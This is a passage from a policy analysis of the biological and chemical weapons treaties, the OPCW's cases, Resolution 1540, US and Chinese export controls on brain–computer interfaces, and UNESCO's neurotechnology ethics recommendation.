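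Mahley was right that visits to declared sites could not prove compliance, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because even a modest risk of exposure can deter a cheat. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, a 17% chance of detection was enough when a secret effort to arm was slow. Visits would also have forced a cheat to build separate, hidden laboratories, with additional staff who might defect. Biopreparat avoided that expense by using institutes that looked civilian. The argument for the protocol is weaker if modern methods allow a state to arm quickly with a small team, because deterrence then requires a much higher chance of detection.

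### A new working group and an offer of AI

The members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group's mandate covers seven topics, including verification. At the conference, members also wanted a mechanism for reviewing new science and another for helping poorer members with peaceful biology. The group works by consensus, so any delegation can block its decisions.

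The group was supposed to finish in December 2025 but ran out of time. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting, which ended after one day, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a commentary by a long-time observer of the treaty. The group met again in February 2026 and made "modest progress" on the last day of that session, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

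By the end of the August session, delegations had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, formally or informally, but each agreed paragraph lapses if the whole document fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification and wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that China supports. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the Italian ambassador who had chaired the 2022 conference warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thought the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, a treaty that bans the use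 of biological weapons but not their possession.

The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the Biological Weapons Convention still had no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports. Even a fully successful session would not change that immediately, because the December 2025 draft proposed another working group to develop verification measures and consider whether to make any of them binding.

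Midway through these talks, the United States appeared to reverse its position. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the treaty's members to spend less time analysing the proposal's details and more time using the political opening.

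The United States gave few details afterward and submitted no working paper to the December 2025 session. At a lunchtime event in Geneva, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his closing paragraph but did not connect it to AI. The officials who spoke with him avoided an audience question about how to make AI reliable enough for the task. The Trench had predicted that little would come of the proposal and concluded that "AI verification system" had never been a concrete concept. American doubts about "legally-binding" text eight months later suggest that this reading was correct.

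Software could detect anomalies such as Iraq's purchases of growth medium among millions of trade records. But it can only analyse the evidence it receives, and the BWC includes no right to collect evidence. A government that would not let an inspector into a laboratory has no obvious reason to give an AI system the laboratory's data.

### What inspectors added to the chemical ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Its general-purpose criterion covers any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm through its effect on life processes, unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit, so an unlisted chemical is still a chemical weapon if someone makes it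 to poison people.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their weapons, the plants that made them and civilian factories that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the destruction of the weapons. They also make routine visits to the civilian factories, about 240 a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, and compare what they find with the declarations.

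Challenge inspections cover sites that a state has not declared. Any member can demand one at short notice anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state may not refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. However, the host can cover sensitive equipment and log off computers so that inspectors learn as little as possible about anything unrelated to the inspection, a procedure called managed access.

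No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. The accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and if the inspectors found nothing, the suspect would look innocent. The accuser might also face a similar demand in return. The threat of an inspection may deter some cheating, but it is hard to take very seriously when nobody has carried it out in nearly thirty years.

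The destruction of declared weapons is the treaty's great achievement. Eight members declared stockpiles, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all of them, about 72,000 tonnes of chemicals. The work took much longer than planned. OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) records that Libya, Russia and the United States all missed an already extended deadline in 2012. Inspectors could see that these states were late, and the states reported on their progress, so the delays didn't raise suspicions of cheating. Circumstances also helped, since many of the weapons were old and dangerous to store, and armies had limited use for them against troops with masks.

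### Syria and the Novichok poisonings

Syria joined the CWC in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed within a year. But the declaration was incomplete. Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017 and repeatedly dropped chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that is not on any of the treaty's lists. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected with Syria's chemical weapons, in addition to the fewer than 30 that Syria had declared.

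Inspectors had established what happened in several attacks, but punishment depended on politics. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the UN team that had blamed Syria for using sarin. The CWC's members can decide by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, so in June 2018 they gave the OPCW itself the power to name those responsible, by 82 to 24 according to al-bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018). Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* reports that in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office, the first such suspension in the OPCW's history. Losing a vote in The Hague matters little to a government fighting for its survival. American missile strikes in 2017 and 2018 did Syria more harm, but they were not part of the treaty, and they didn't end the use of chemical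 weapons either.

The Novichok cases revealed another weakness, which is that inspectors who check declared stocks will not find an undeclared bottle of nerve agent, and a few millilitres are enough for an assassination. Novichoks are a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret while their government was negotiating the CWC. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, somebody used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. He survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a similar agent. Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack and many Western governments blamed it for both, while Russia denied any involvement.

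Governments still avoided a challenge inspection. Instead, 45 of them sent Russia written questions about Navalny. According to the US government's *Condition 10 C Report*, Russia's reply did not answer them in substance. Western states expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats after Salisbury, and after the attack on Navalny they imposed sanctions, including on alleged members of the team that poisoned him. In 2019 the CWC's members, including Russia, agreed to add Novichoks to the treaty's lists. The general-purpose criterion had already made them illegal, but states now had to declare them.

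### Gas in a Moscow theatre

On 23 October 2002, about 40 Chechen militants seized the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow with more than 800 people inside and threatened to blow it up. Three days later, Russian special forces pumped an aerosol into the building, waited for it to take effect and stormed in. According to Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*, the chemicals killed 125 people. In a statement reported in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, the US State Department put the number of dead hostages at 129. The figures may differ partly because the militants shot a few hostages.

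Russian officials said only that the chemical used in the Moscow theatre siege was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller. James Riches and colleagues at Porton Down, Britain's defence laboratory, later tested clothing from two British survivors and urine from a third. Their *Analysis of Clothing and Urine from Moscow Theatre Siege Casualties* (2012) identified carfentanil, which vets use to sedate large animals, and remifentanil, a surgical anaesthetic.

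Opioids act on receptors in the brain to dull pain and cause sleep, but they also slow breathing, so a large enough dose suffocates the patient. An anaesthetist can adjust the dose and support breathing for one patient, but nobody can do this for a crowd. Suppose a drug puts people to sleep at a dose of 1 and kills them at 5, and people near a vent inhale ten times as much as people in the far corner. A cloud strong enough to put everyone to sleep would then give those near the vent twice the lethal dose. In Moscow, rescuers laid unconscious people on their backs, where some choked, and many medics did not know which drug they were treating. The European Court of Human Rights accepted Russia's decision to use the gas in an emergency but ruled in 2011 that the rescue had been badly planned.

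The gas's legality under the CWC was less clear. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) lists four purposes for which the treaty permits toxic chemicals: peaceful uses such as medicine and farming, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not rely on poisoning as a method of warfare, and law enforcement. Law enforcement includes "domestic riot control", for which governments had mainly tear gas in mind, but the word "includes" implies that police may use other chemicals too. A state could therefore cite law enforcement as its reason to develop an incapacitating drug, test it as an aerosol and put it in grenades that would also work in a war.

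The OPCW's members took 19 years to narrow the law enforcement exemption. On 1 December 2021 they adopted Decision C-26/DEC.10, published as OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). Under its main paragraph, the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision draws on the OPCW's scientific advisers, who found that these chemicals can have a very low safety margin as aerosols because they spread unevenly, affect people differently and have to work fast. Police may still use tear gas, which irritates the eyes and airways for a short time.

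The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions. Russia, China, Iran, Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, Laos, Nicaragua, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe voted against. India, Pakistan and South Africa were among those that abstained. The conference had suspended Syria's voting rights that spring. Quinn notes in *OPCW*, a summary of the conference, that several governments abstained because they believed such decisions should require consensus.

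Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, complained to the state news agency TASS that the decision didn't specify which chemicals it covered, although about 10,000 such substances have uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. This is not a strong objection, because the decision concerns police releasing any of these chemicals as aerosols and leaves other permitted purposes alone, so hospitals can still use fentanyl. A list would also have encouraged chemists to make variants that weren't on it.

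The decision's legal force is more doubtful. South Korea, which voted in favour, said the decision created no obligations and only recorded a common understanding. Ten states have openly rejected that understanding. The US government says it promoted the decision partly because it suspected two of them, Russia and Iran, of developing these chemicals for offensive purposes. Inspectors can do little to check compliance, because fentanyl and its relatives are not on the treaty's schedules, hospitals everywhere need them, and carfentanil is so potent that a few kilograms contain an enormous number of doses. The decision also covers only aerosols, so it would not stop police from injecting a detainee with a sedative before an interrogation.

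Still, the decision is a real gain. If investigators found opioid-filled grenades in a police depot, the government that owned them could no longer rely on the law-enforcement exemption without contradicting the declared view of 85 states. The decision was possible only because the CWC allows a vote. Under the BWC's practice of consensus, any one of the ten opponents could have blocked it.

### Which brain technologies the treaties cover

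The two treaties cover substances and the means of delivering them. A device that affects the brain by electricity, magnetism or sound contains no toxic chemical or germ, so neither treaty covers it, however harmful its use may be.

| Technology in hostile use | Covered by |
|---|---|
| Opioid or anaesthetic released as an aerosol | CWC |
| Toxin, or a natural brain-signalling peptide made as a weapon | Both |
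| Virus engineered to alter brain cells | BWC |
| Implanted pump that releases an incapacitating drug | CWC, for the drug and for a pump designed as a weapon |
| Electrical, magnetic or ultrasound stimulator | Neither |
| Brain–computer interface, implanted or worn, and its decoder | Neither |

Some technologies combine the two kinds of action. In optogenetics, researchers use a virus to insert light-sensitive genes into brain cells and then control those cells with light. If somebody did this to an unwilling victim, the virus could fall under the BWC but the lamp probably would not. Doctors can also use focused ultrasound to open the blood-brain barrier so that a medicine can enter the brain. An attacker who used this method to deliver a poison would violate the CWC because of the poison, but the treaty would cover the ultrasound machine only if somebody had specifically designed it for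 such an attack.

Mantellassi and Madziwa take a broader view, suggesting that the treaties would still cover any capability that has "no justification for peaceful, protective or prophylactic purposes", even if it did not come from the life sciences. This stretches the text, because the peaceful-purpose test in Article I of the BWC applies to biological agents and toxins, and a magnetic stimulator is neither. They are more convincing when they say that a device outside both treaties would raise the prior question of whether it is a weapon at all.

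The bans on biological and chemical weapons don't cover most of the military projects under way. Neither a headset that measures a pilot's fatigue nor an electric current that keeps the pilot awake is used to attack anyone. The treaties also permit drugs used this way. An air force may give its own crews stimulant pills because it is not using the drug's toxic properties as a method of warfare. The conventions were meant to protect people from being poisoned, not to protect soldiers from enhancement by their own commanders.

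If states applied a similar criterion to devices and banned brain stimulators "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, the quantity test would do very little. Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium exposed Iraq's weapons work because no hospital system needs that much, but a thousand stimulators in a military depot might be for depressed veterans or for pilots. Quantity is also a poor test for AI models, since anyone who can duplicate a model needs only one copy. This is another reason why so many proposals for limiting AI begin with chips.

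Mantellassi and Madziwa consider it premature to negotiate a new agreement on neurotechnology, although they think one may become necessary. Their view seems right for weapons that would disable an enemy's brain at a distance, because nobody has publicly shown that such a device works. Coercive questioning with a brain scanner or stimulator is a more immediate danger. States could ban that practice without agreeing on what counts as a weapon, much as the 2021 decision bans a way of using a drug rather than the drug itself.

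### Resolution 1540 and non-state groups

Treaties bind governments, but some people who want these weapons act without a government's support. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Its earlier attempts to spread anthrax had failed, partly because it used a harmless strain. In 2001 letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist in a legitimate biodefence programme at a US Army laboratory.

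Both conventions require member states to forbid their citizens from doing what the state may not do, but many had never passed the necessary laws. The discovery that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology through a private network made the gap look urgent. In April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including states outside the treaties. Members may not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also secure the relevant materials, control exports, and make it a crime for such actors to acquire these weapons.

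The resolution passed because Russia, China and the United States, though rivals, all feared terrorists armed with these weapons, and none had to give up any weapon of its own or admit an inspector. The Council could also act far more quickly than a treaty conference. Critics objected that 15 governments had in effect legislated for the whole world, and some countries resented having to write laws they had no part in designing.

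Compliance has been uneven. A Council committee collects reports and matches states that need help with states that offer it, but it has no inspectors and does not punish governments for weak laws. This leaves much of the weakest-link problem unsolved, because terrorists can buy materials wherever controls are poorest. Even a state with excellent laws may miss a shipment if it has few trained customs officers.

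The resolution does not cover brain–computer interfaces or AI models as such. The duty it places on states to control exports extends to "related materials" for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which it defines by reference to treaties and existing control lists. A government worried about who is buying neurotechnology has to add it to its own export-control list or persuade other suppliers to list it jointly.

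## Export controls on brain–computer interfaces

The United States has been considering export controls on brain–computer interfaces since 2018 but still has no rule on them. An export control is a national rule that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or to send goods to listed buyers. A government can adopt one without a rival's consent, and its own armed forces can still use what it denies to others. For example, the US Air Force could keep paying for EEG headsets while American officials stopped China's air force from buying them.

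### Two requests for comments

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the US Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. That November, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses most dual-use exports, published a list of 14 broad categories that might qualify, including brain–computer interfaces and AI.

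About 13 of the comments the bureau received concerned BCIs, and most were warnings, according to its summary in *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Export Controls* (2021). One respondent noted that BCIs were already available in other countries. Another feared that broad controls would hinder research on devices for disabled people, and an aerospace respondent expected them to discourage companies from sharing information. A fourth wanted the bureau to control only technologies exclusive to the United States, and to focus on the know-how for developing a device rather than for making or using one.

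The 2021 document was a second request for comments, with 12 questions. The bureau asked whether BCIs could give the United States or an adversary a "qualitative military or intelligence advantage", whether software or sensors were improving faster, and whether controlling one would hurt American companies more than controlling the other. Such basic questions after three years suggest that the bureau didn't yet know what it would put on a control list. It also noted that 15–30% of people were thought unable to produce brain signals strong enough to operate a BCI, which is a serious drawback in military equipment.

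### Listing a buyer

Comments closed on 10 December 2021. A week later, new restrictions took effect on China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes. The bureau accused them of using biotechnology to support the Chinese military, including for "purported brain-control weaponry", as quoted by The Washington Times (2021). It gave few details and published no evidence that such a weapon existed. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, more broadly accused China of using biotechnology to control its people and repress minorities, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 37 Entities to Entity list for Supporting Chinese, Iranian Militaries*.

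The bureau added the Academy to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that exporters need special permission to supply. This control applies to a buyer rather than to an item.

| | Control on an item | Control on a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| What officials define | A product, by its technical features | An organisation, by name |
| What the exporter checks | The product and its destination | The customer |
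| How it can fail | Military and civilian versions look alike, or a new design falls outside the definition | The buyer orders through a distributor, a subsidiary or a new name |

The Academy's entry covers every item under US export regulations, and the bureau refuses licences by default. A company can therefore break the law by selling goods that appear on no control list. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026) reports that Coastal PVA Technology, which makes semiconductor equipment, did this by selling to listed Chinese companies and settled the case in April 2026.

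Restricting named buyers is a sensible shortcut when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, because nobody has to decide whether an EEG amplifier is part of a weapon. But the method is blunt, because the listing also blocks equipment for the Academy's other research. Its listed institutes work on blood transfusion, disease control and toxicology, among other subjects, and its scientists helped develop one of China's Covid-19 vaccines.

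The Entity List's strictness also depends on the officials who grant licences. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, the Biden administration approved more than 2,100 licences for companies on the list, while the bureau approved 16 between the second and fourth quarters of 2025. That is about 44 a month compared with fewer than two. The report was written to flatter the current administration, and most of the earlier licences were for two companies, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, but the difference is still very large. Subsidiaries are another weakness. In 2025 the bureau published an "Affiliates Rule" to cover companies at least half-owned by listed organisations, then paused it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

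### The 2023 conference and the missing rule

In February 2023 the bureau held a two-day meeting and published the slides as *Brain Computer Interface Export Controls Conference* (2023). The first invited speaker was Blair Casey, who ran the Team Gleason Foundation, a charity for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). ALS gradually paralyses people and usually kills them within two to five years of diagnosis. Casey named people who were living with ALS or had died of it, and argued that their quality of life would not improve without continued innovation in technologies such as BCIs. He was pleading for access more than objecting to a particular rule, since the bureau had not proposed one. The explicit objections are in the written comments from 2018.

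Tongele Tongele, a bureau official, explained that a rule would have to name specific hardware, software or technical information, rather than "brain–computer interfaces" in general, and give measurable parameters and a reason for controlling each item. These requirements are hard to meet for this technology. If officials required a licence for any recorder with more than 1,000 channels, a drone operator's 32-electrode headset would be exempt, while a university's equipment for recording from mice might need a licence. Controlling the decoder would be no easier, because US export rules don't apply to published research, and scientists publish many of their decoding methods.

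Neural data fits the rules even less well. Lucille Tournas of the Institute of Neuroethics told the conference that personal data did not fit easily into the bureau's categories of commodities, software and technology. A separate Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' health and biometric data to China since 2025, but it does not control exports of devices.

Mike Wolmetz of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the US military, offered what may be the best reason for delaying export controls. He thought that surgical implants were unlikely to spread widely and that the strategic advantage might come from future non-surgical devices, if their resolution came close to that of implants. If he is right, the devices most worth controlling did not yet exist in 2023.

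The closest thing to a BCI rule since then is *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), which the bureau published in January 2025. It affects BCIs only indirectly, by controlling advanced flow cytometers, which measure large numbers of cells one by one, and some mass spectrometers, which identify molecules. According to BioProcess International's *Department of Commerce cracks down on biotechnology exports*, the bureau feared that "countries of concern" would use these instruments to produce data for training AI, which could then help develop brain–machine interfaces, among other things.

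On 4 June 2026 the White House budget office received another rule from the bureau for review, called "Critical Technologies Controls". As an interim final rule, it can take effect before the public has commented. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) called the rule's published description too vague to show what it would cover. It might cover BCIs, because the government's list of critical technologies includes human–machine interfaces. In August, Platt's *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race* (2026) said the United States still had no final rule on BCIs. A selection of later trade-law headlines beside Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Laboratory Instruments to Address Biotech Risks*, running to 19 November 2026, includes new restrictions on AI chips and critical minerals but nothing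 on BCIs.

### The Plexon case

Without a rule controlling the items themselves, the bureau has had to rely on the Entity List. On 14 August 2026 it announced a settlement with Plexon, a small Dallas company that makes equipment for neuroscience laboratories. Plexon had exported eight neural recording systems to the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, a listed party, between February 2022 and August 2023, according to MLex's *US BIS announces enforcement settlement with Plexon Inc* (2026).

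The systems record from electrodes in animals' brains and sort the electrical spikes by the neuron that produced them. Export Law Blog's *Company Fined $1.7M for Export of Animal Mind-Reading Machine* reports that the Academy ordered through Plexon's Asian distributor, with which there was an existing sales relationship, and that Plexon built the systems in Dallas and shipped them through the distributor. There is no sign that the distributor told Plexon who the customer was, but an exporter is liable whether or not it knew. The first export came only eight weeks after the Academy's listing took effect.

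The bureau set a penalty of $1.7 million, or more than $200,000 per system, and a five-year export ban. It suspended both for five years. It will then waive them if Plexon submits an external audit of its export controls on time and commits no further violations, according to a summary of the order by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The equipment itself mattered little. Under its alleged classification, 4A994.k, a civilian university in China could generally have bought the same recorder without a licence. In the bureau's system, the 4 stands for computers, the A for equipment, and a number in the 900s for a mixed group of controls that includes anti-terrorism and crime control.

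In its documents, the bureau nevertheless called the system a "brain-machine interface" and cited the 2018 request for comments, which had created no controls. Export Law Blog objects to this and adds that the device doesn't meet the bureau's own definition of a BCI. In 2021 the bureau had defined BCIs as linking a brain and an external device "with bidirectional information flow", but Plexon's system only receives signals from a rat's brain.

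The blog is right that a recorder isn't a BCI, but the direction of the signals is a poor reason. Almost everyone would call an implant that lets a paralysed person type a BCI, even if it only reads signals. The bureau's next sentence in 2021 described BCIs as turning brain signals into commands, a step Plexon's recorder lacks. The recorder is still useful for building a BCI, and Plexon advertises its equipment as a foundation for work on brain–machine interfaces. Whether the recorder counted as a BCI didn't affect the legal result, because selling any regulated item to the Academy without a licence would have broken the rules. Under an item rule, the definition would matter a great deal. One that required two-way signals would miss most of today's BCIs, while one broad enough to include Plexon's recorder would affect neuroscience laboratories everywhere.

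The case deters sellers by giving other small manufacturers a good reason to make their distributors identify the final customer. The Academy, however, has suffered no announced penalty. It received eight systems over about 18 months, and the settlement came nearly three years after the last one arrived. China had never promised not to buy such equipment, so buying it put no agreement at risk.

### Do American controls push research abroad?

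One respondent to the 2018 request warned that strict American controls could drive research to advanced countries in Europe, Asia and elsewhere in the Americas that had no such controls, and cited commercial satellites as one example. The United States began to regulate satellites as munitions in 1999, and a European manufacturer responded by selling satellites without restricted American parts. Congress allowed looser rules more than a decade later. Analysts disagree about how much business American companies lost because of the rules, but some customers were clearly willing to choose a satellite to avoid a US licence.

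The same could happen with BCIs because American controls can apply to foreign products that contain American parts. A foreign product generally comes under US rules if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, as Tournas told the 2023 conference. If that share is 30% for a German headset, the manufacturer can escape the rules by replacing controlled American parts worth 6% of the headset's value with European ones. An American supplier then loses a customer because of a control meant to preserve an American lead, and the headset can still go to China if German rules allow it.

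The objection that foreign buyers will go to other suppliers is strong for headbands and laboratory recorders, which companies make in many countries. The designs for one multichannel recorder, Open Ephys, are free for anyone to use. The objection is weaker for a device that only one or two companies can make, such as an implant with thousands of flexible electrodes. A narrow control on such implants would probably do American industry little harm, but it would also do little to restrict fatigue monitoring and drone control, which armed forces are mostly trying to do with wearable devices.

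Several respondents said controls should be imposed jointly with allies. The bureau was sympathetic, and the 2018 act requires the State Department to propose that the relevant international groups also control any technology controlled under it. But allies also face a coordination problem. If they all refuse to sell, the buyer can't get the technology, but an ally that refuses while the others sell loses the business and gains no security. If all but one refuse, the remaining supplier can charge a high price, which gives it a reason to sell.

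### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the lists outside it

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries founded in 1996, is the main forum for joint controls on dual-use technology. Its members agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, then write them into their own laws. The arrangement isn't a treaty, and each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. CoCom, its stricter Cold War predecessor, let members block one another's exports to the Soviet bloc.

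The Wassenaar Arrangement changes its control lists by consensus, so Russia, a member and a target of Western export controls, can veto any change. China, also a target, is not a member and has no duty to apply the lists.

The members could still reach consensus in December 2021, when they agreed to control four emerging technologies that the United States then added to its own rules. These were two semiconductor materials, software for designing advanced chips, and a combustion technology for turbine engines, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Western governments have since complained that Russia blocks new entries to the control list.

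Several governments have adopted matching national control lists. In September 2024 the United States imposed worldwide controls on quantum computers, some chip-making tools, advanced transistor technology and equipment for printing metal parts, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the relevant international group did not yet control these items, but said that several partner countries had adopted consistent rules. These included Britain, France, Canada and Japan. The bureau also created a licence exception for exports to countries with matching controls, which gives countries a reason to join rather than remain the last supplier.

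Matching national control lists avoid the Russian veto, but they work best when few countries make the product. A few allies supply the most advanced chip-making machines, so an agreement among them can greatly restrict China's access. An agreement on EEG amplifiers would need many more countries and would still leave out China, which makes its own. Governments would also have to agree on how to describe the item, which the United States has not managed to do even on its own.

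### China's programme and its own controls

The case for controls assumes that the United States has a lead to protect. In *Neurotechnology and international security*, Kosal and Putney (2023) built a framework to predict when commercial and military users in the United States and China would adopt BCIs. They found that China had started its national brain project later and with less money, but had other advantages that made it more likely to adopt BCIs earlier. They warned that a country that adopts BCIs late may be unable to set international norms for their use, especially in war, and that its citizens may expose private data by using foreign devices. On this view, a control that slowed American companies could do strategic as well as commercial harm.

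The commercial part of the prediction has held up fairly well. In March 2026, Chinese regulators approved NEO, an implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle, for routine sale. Platt describes it as the first invasive BCI for movement to be approved for such sale anywhere. NEO sits on the membrane around the brain and reads signals through eight sensors, which lets some people with spinal injuries move a hand in a robotic glove. China's health insurance authority had already prepared a pricing category and gave NEO a billing code within 48 hours.

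China's government plan for 2026 to 2030 names brain–computer interfaces (BCIs) among six industries to cultivate. Official guidelines call for major technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three globally competitive companies by 2030. Venture investors put about $890 million into Chinese BCI companies in the first half of 2026, more than four times the total for all of 2025.

Being approved first doesn't make NEO the best device. Neuralink's implant has more than 1,000 electrodes to NEO's eight, and three American companies, Neuralink, Synchron and Merge Labs, together raised over $1 billion in one funding round each. NEO is a medical device, so it provides no evidence about military adoption. Platt reports that the Pentagon says Chinese military researchers are studying brain interfaces as a way to enhance soldiers' thinking, which shows interest but not use.

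Scientists can take their expertise abroad even when export controls block equipment. Charles Lieber, a former Harvard chemist whom a US court convicted in 2021 of lying about his ties to a Chinese recruitment programme, now runs a state-backed BCI institute in Shenzhen. American rules treat the release of controlled know-how to a foreigner as an export, but they can't stop a scientist from using the knowledge in his published work abroad.

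China and the European Union also have no export regimes specifically for BCIs, according to Platt. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said it would require exporters to register before shipping 40 more products in AI, biotechnology and solar power, as Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports. It is unclear whether any BCI is among them.

China has its own version of the Entity List. In June 2026 the ministry barred exports of dual-use items to ten American organisations, including two drone companies and two producers of rare-earth minerals, according to China Military's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). The ban also applies to people in other countries who pass on dual-use items of Chinese origin to them. None of the ten is known for making BCIs. But if Beijing added Neuralink, a distributor in Singapore could break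 Chinese law by selling it a restricted Chinese component, much as Plexon broke American law by supplying the Academy.

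## The UNESCO Recommendation on neurotechnology and other non-binding rules

Export controls restrict who can buy neurotechnology. Most international standards on how governments and companies may use it are soft law, which states adopt without a legal duty to follow it. UNESCO's members adopted the broadest of these standards, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, in November 2025. UNESCO is the UN agency for education, science and culture, and its 194 members include the United States, China and Russia.

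### How UNESCO's members reached a text

Work on the Recommendation began in 2019 and took six years, according to Smedley (2025), writing for the UK National Commission for UNESCO. A wider consultation began in 2021. In November 2023 the General Conference, where all UNESCO's members meet, ordered a formal text. A group of experts led by the French neurologist Hervé Chneiweiss and the American law professor Nita Farahany wrote the first draft, drawing on more than 8,000 contributions, according to UNESCO's press release *Ethics of neurotechnology*. Governments revised the draft for a week in May 2025 and approved the result unanimously, as The Sociable reported in *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025).

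The General Conference adopted the Recommendation in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, on 11 November 2025, according to the reference to UNESCO's official document in *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of research on reconstructing mental images from brain activity. UN News (2025) reported a formal adoption on 5 November, and UNESCO's press release that day also called the text adopted. But UNESCO (2025) had announced in October that members would vote on 12 or 13 November, so the 5 November vote was probably in a committee of the conference. The Recommendation took effect on 12 November, which Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* gives as the adoption date.

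### What states should do

The table draws mainly on *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, a brochure the UK National Commission for UNESCO produced with the Canadian and German commissions.

| Subject | What states should do |
|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Require an explicit opt-in or another legal basis before anyone collects or shares neural data, except in a life-threatening emergency |
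| Consent | Let people make a free and informed choice, and let them stop at any time |
| Children | Allow medical and other well-justified uses, but not performance enhancement for healthy children |
| Workplaces | Keep use strictly voluntary, give workers a say in the decision, and stop employers from collecting neural data outside working hours |
| Coercion | Prevent social control, attempts to enforce political conformity, and "arbitrary and/or unlawful surveillance of mental states" |

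The Recommendation's privacy rules extend beyond brain recordings. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) gives the example of an employer who receives a score labelling a job applicant emotionally unstable. The applicant faces the same problem whether the score comes from a headset or from old social media posts. California's 2024 law on neural data excludes anything inferred from non-neural sources, so an employer could avoid the law by using the posts. The Recommendation applies the same principles to both sources, but Horiuchi points out that it doesn't specify what should trigger regulation, or which duties should apply to collecting data and which to using the results.

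UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit each new recommendation to their national authorities within a year and to report on what they have done about it. Under UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024), states would evaluate their own policies. UNESCO would provide a method for judging a country's readiness, another for assessing ethical impact, and a network of experts, but nobody would inspect laboratories, workplaces or prisons.

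### The missing clause on weapons

The opening paragraphs of the 2024 draft promoted peaceful uses of neurotechnology and warned of ethical threats from "military and security applications". A later paragraph opposed the "development or deployment of weapons targeted at the nervous system" and non-consensual interrogation.

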